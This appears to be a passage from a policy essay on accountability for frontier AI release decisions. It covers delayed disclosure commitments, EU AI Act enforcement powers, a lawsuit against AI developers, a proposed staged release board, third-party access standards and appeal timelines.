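A dated promise can limit how long a developer keeps its evidence secret. OpenAI promised to discuss its GPT-2 strategy again in six months, and it did. Anthropic tied the wider release of a model like Mythos to better safeguards instead of a date. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell when the release would happen or check whether Anthropic had met its condition.

When Heron's developer announces the restriction, it could publish a hash of its full test report, as Anthropic does with its reports of software flaws. It could also name an evaluator who has read the report, and promise to publish the report in six months unless the evaluator confirms that doing so would still help attackers. Critics couldn't see the evidence during those six months, but the developer would know that any exaggeration would probably be discovered.

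Secrecy also becomes harder to justify as other models catch up. By September, attackers could download a model with hacking abilities similar to Mythos Preview's, so they would probably have learned less from details of Anthropic's April tests than they would have in April.

The main weakness of a voluntary promise is that a company can break it and suffer only embarrassment. A regulator or a contract with the evaluator could make the promise binding.

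### What the EU can demand

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, request documents and information about a general-purpose model from its developer. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if that material isn't enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

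If the evaluation reveals a serious problem, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that builds on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about a breach, and a panel of independent scientists can send the office alerts. The public has no equivalent right to force an investigation.

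RUSI contrasts the EU's published powers with the US review, whose threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot examine it. Companies can read the European rules and challenge the Commission's decisions in court. But the EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it, and RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

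The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August, and there is no public sign yet that it has used them to restrict or withdraw a frontier model. They would also do little for someone who objects to a developer withholding a model. The Commission can remove a dangerous model from the market, but Articles 91 to 93 don't let it order Anthropic to give a Portuguese hospital access to a model it is withholding.

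### Taking developers to court

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

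A lawsuit could give critics more power to obtain secret information about a release decision than any of the voluntary arrangements does. If the case goes far enough, the court can order the companies to hand over internal documents and let the plaintiffs question witnesses under oath. A judge can keep trade secrets confidential while still letting the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts examine them.

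To sue under California's unfair competition law, the plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, which is difficult when the main harm is a future catastrophe. They also have to persuade a judge that developing a powerful model is unfair or unlawful in itself. A narrower claim, such as one from a fraud victim about a particular model, might be easier to prove but would come after the harm.

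Using a company's honest account of a model's dangers as evidence for shutting the company down could also lead its lawyers to want less in future accounts. Mandatory disclosure would reduce this problem, because the company couldn't avoid the risk by keeping quiet.

By early December the suit was three weeks old and had not changed any release. Courts can in principle hear both kinds of complaint, but they may take years, and the restriction that Anthropic's customer challenged in June ended within weeks.

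### Who would sit on a release board?

In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral staged release board. The board would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but its success would depend on who sat on it, what criteria they used and what recourse rejected applicants had.

Neutral members for a review panel would be hard to find. The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for developers, for evaluators who need developers' cooperation, or for governments with their own interests. Rival developers shouldn't decide, because they might learn each other's secrets, and an agreement between them about who gets a product could break competition law.

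Anthropic requires evaluators to have relevant expertise and hold no equity in the company. A board could start by applying the same rule to its members. It could also let the developer give evidence but not vote, and reserve a place for someone from the smaller organisations that early-access programmes tend to leave out.

When deciding who gets access during a defender-first window, the board could consider how many people depend on an applicant's software, whether the applicant can repair it, and how well the applicant protects its accounts. The board would need to publish these criteria before anyone applied. RUSI objects that "trusted partner" is a political designation used in place of a technical one. An independent researcher can answer a specific complaint, such as that their account lacks protection against phishing, but not a general complaint that they aren't trusted.

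RUSI's 2026 proposal for shared access standards would help with the criteria. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. It proposes that developers and governments first agree on minimum disclosures and a common vocabulary, and write formal standards later. It also proposes limiting access to what the user needs and ending it after a set time.

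A RUSI taskforce paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), lists six kinds of access, from sending a model questions to inspecting its internals and training data. It rates each kind against seven security risks, such as theft of the model or of a user's password, and matches the risks with precautions. The paper draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from frontier laboratories.

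An evaluator could use such a table to contest a refusal. If Heron's developer refused question-and-answer access for fear that the weights would be stolen, the evaluator could point out that such access carries much less risk of theft than a copy of the files. The developer would then have to give a better reason or offer access with extra precautions.

But the taskforce's framework covers only outside evaluators of closed models. It doesn't help a water company that wants to scan its software, or anyone who objects to publishing a model's weights. Google supported the project. That doesn't invalidate the ratings, but it is a good reason to let people without ties to a developer revise them.

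RUSI also suggests several bodies that could continue the work, including its own taskforce, the network of government AI safety and security institutes, and the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could help write technical standards. But if it also heard appeals, developers would be judging complaints about themselves.

An appeal would have to be quick. American health insurance provides a useful comparison: when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment, an independent reviewer generally has 45 days to decide a standard case and 72 hours for an urgent one. Suppose a defender had appealed on the first day of Mythos Preview's 63-day window and won. Using the same illustrative rates as before, and counting the time that attackers spend searching during the appeal, the defender's chance of a head start would be:

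| Time to decide the appeal | Access left before public release | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal needed | 63 days | 33% |
| 72 hours | 60 days | 31% |
| 45 days | 18 days | 10% |

A 45-day appeal would remove most of the value of early access. GPT-5.6's 13-day preview, for example, would have ended long before the decision. A board would therefore need standing members and a simple test for urgent cases. It could give a user limited, monitored access while it considered a harder case, as long as the developer could withdraw that access.

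Complaints about a premature release would need the opposite default. If someone presented credible evidence that a model's weights were dangerous, the board would have to delay publication while it investigated. The board would also need a deadline, or a competitor could keep a harmless model off the market by filing repeated complaints.

A board or shared standard would bind only developers that had agreed to it, unless a law required compliance. A voluntary board could begin by reviewing refusals of hosted access, because a developer can carry out a ruling by opening an account and can close it if the user abuses it. Developers would probably be slower to let outsiders delay the publication of weights, even though they can't undo publication.
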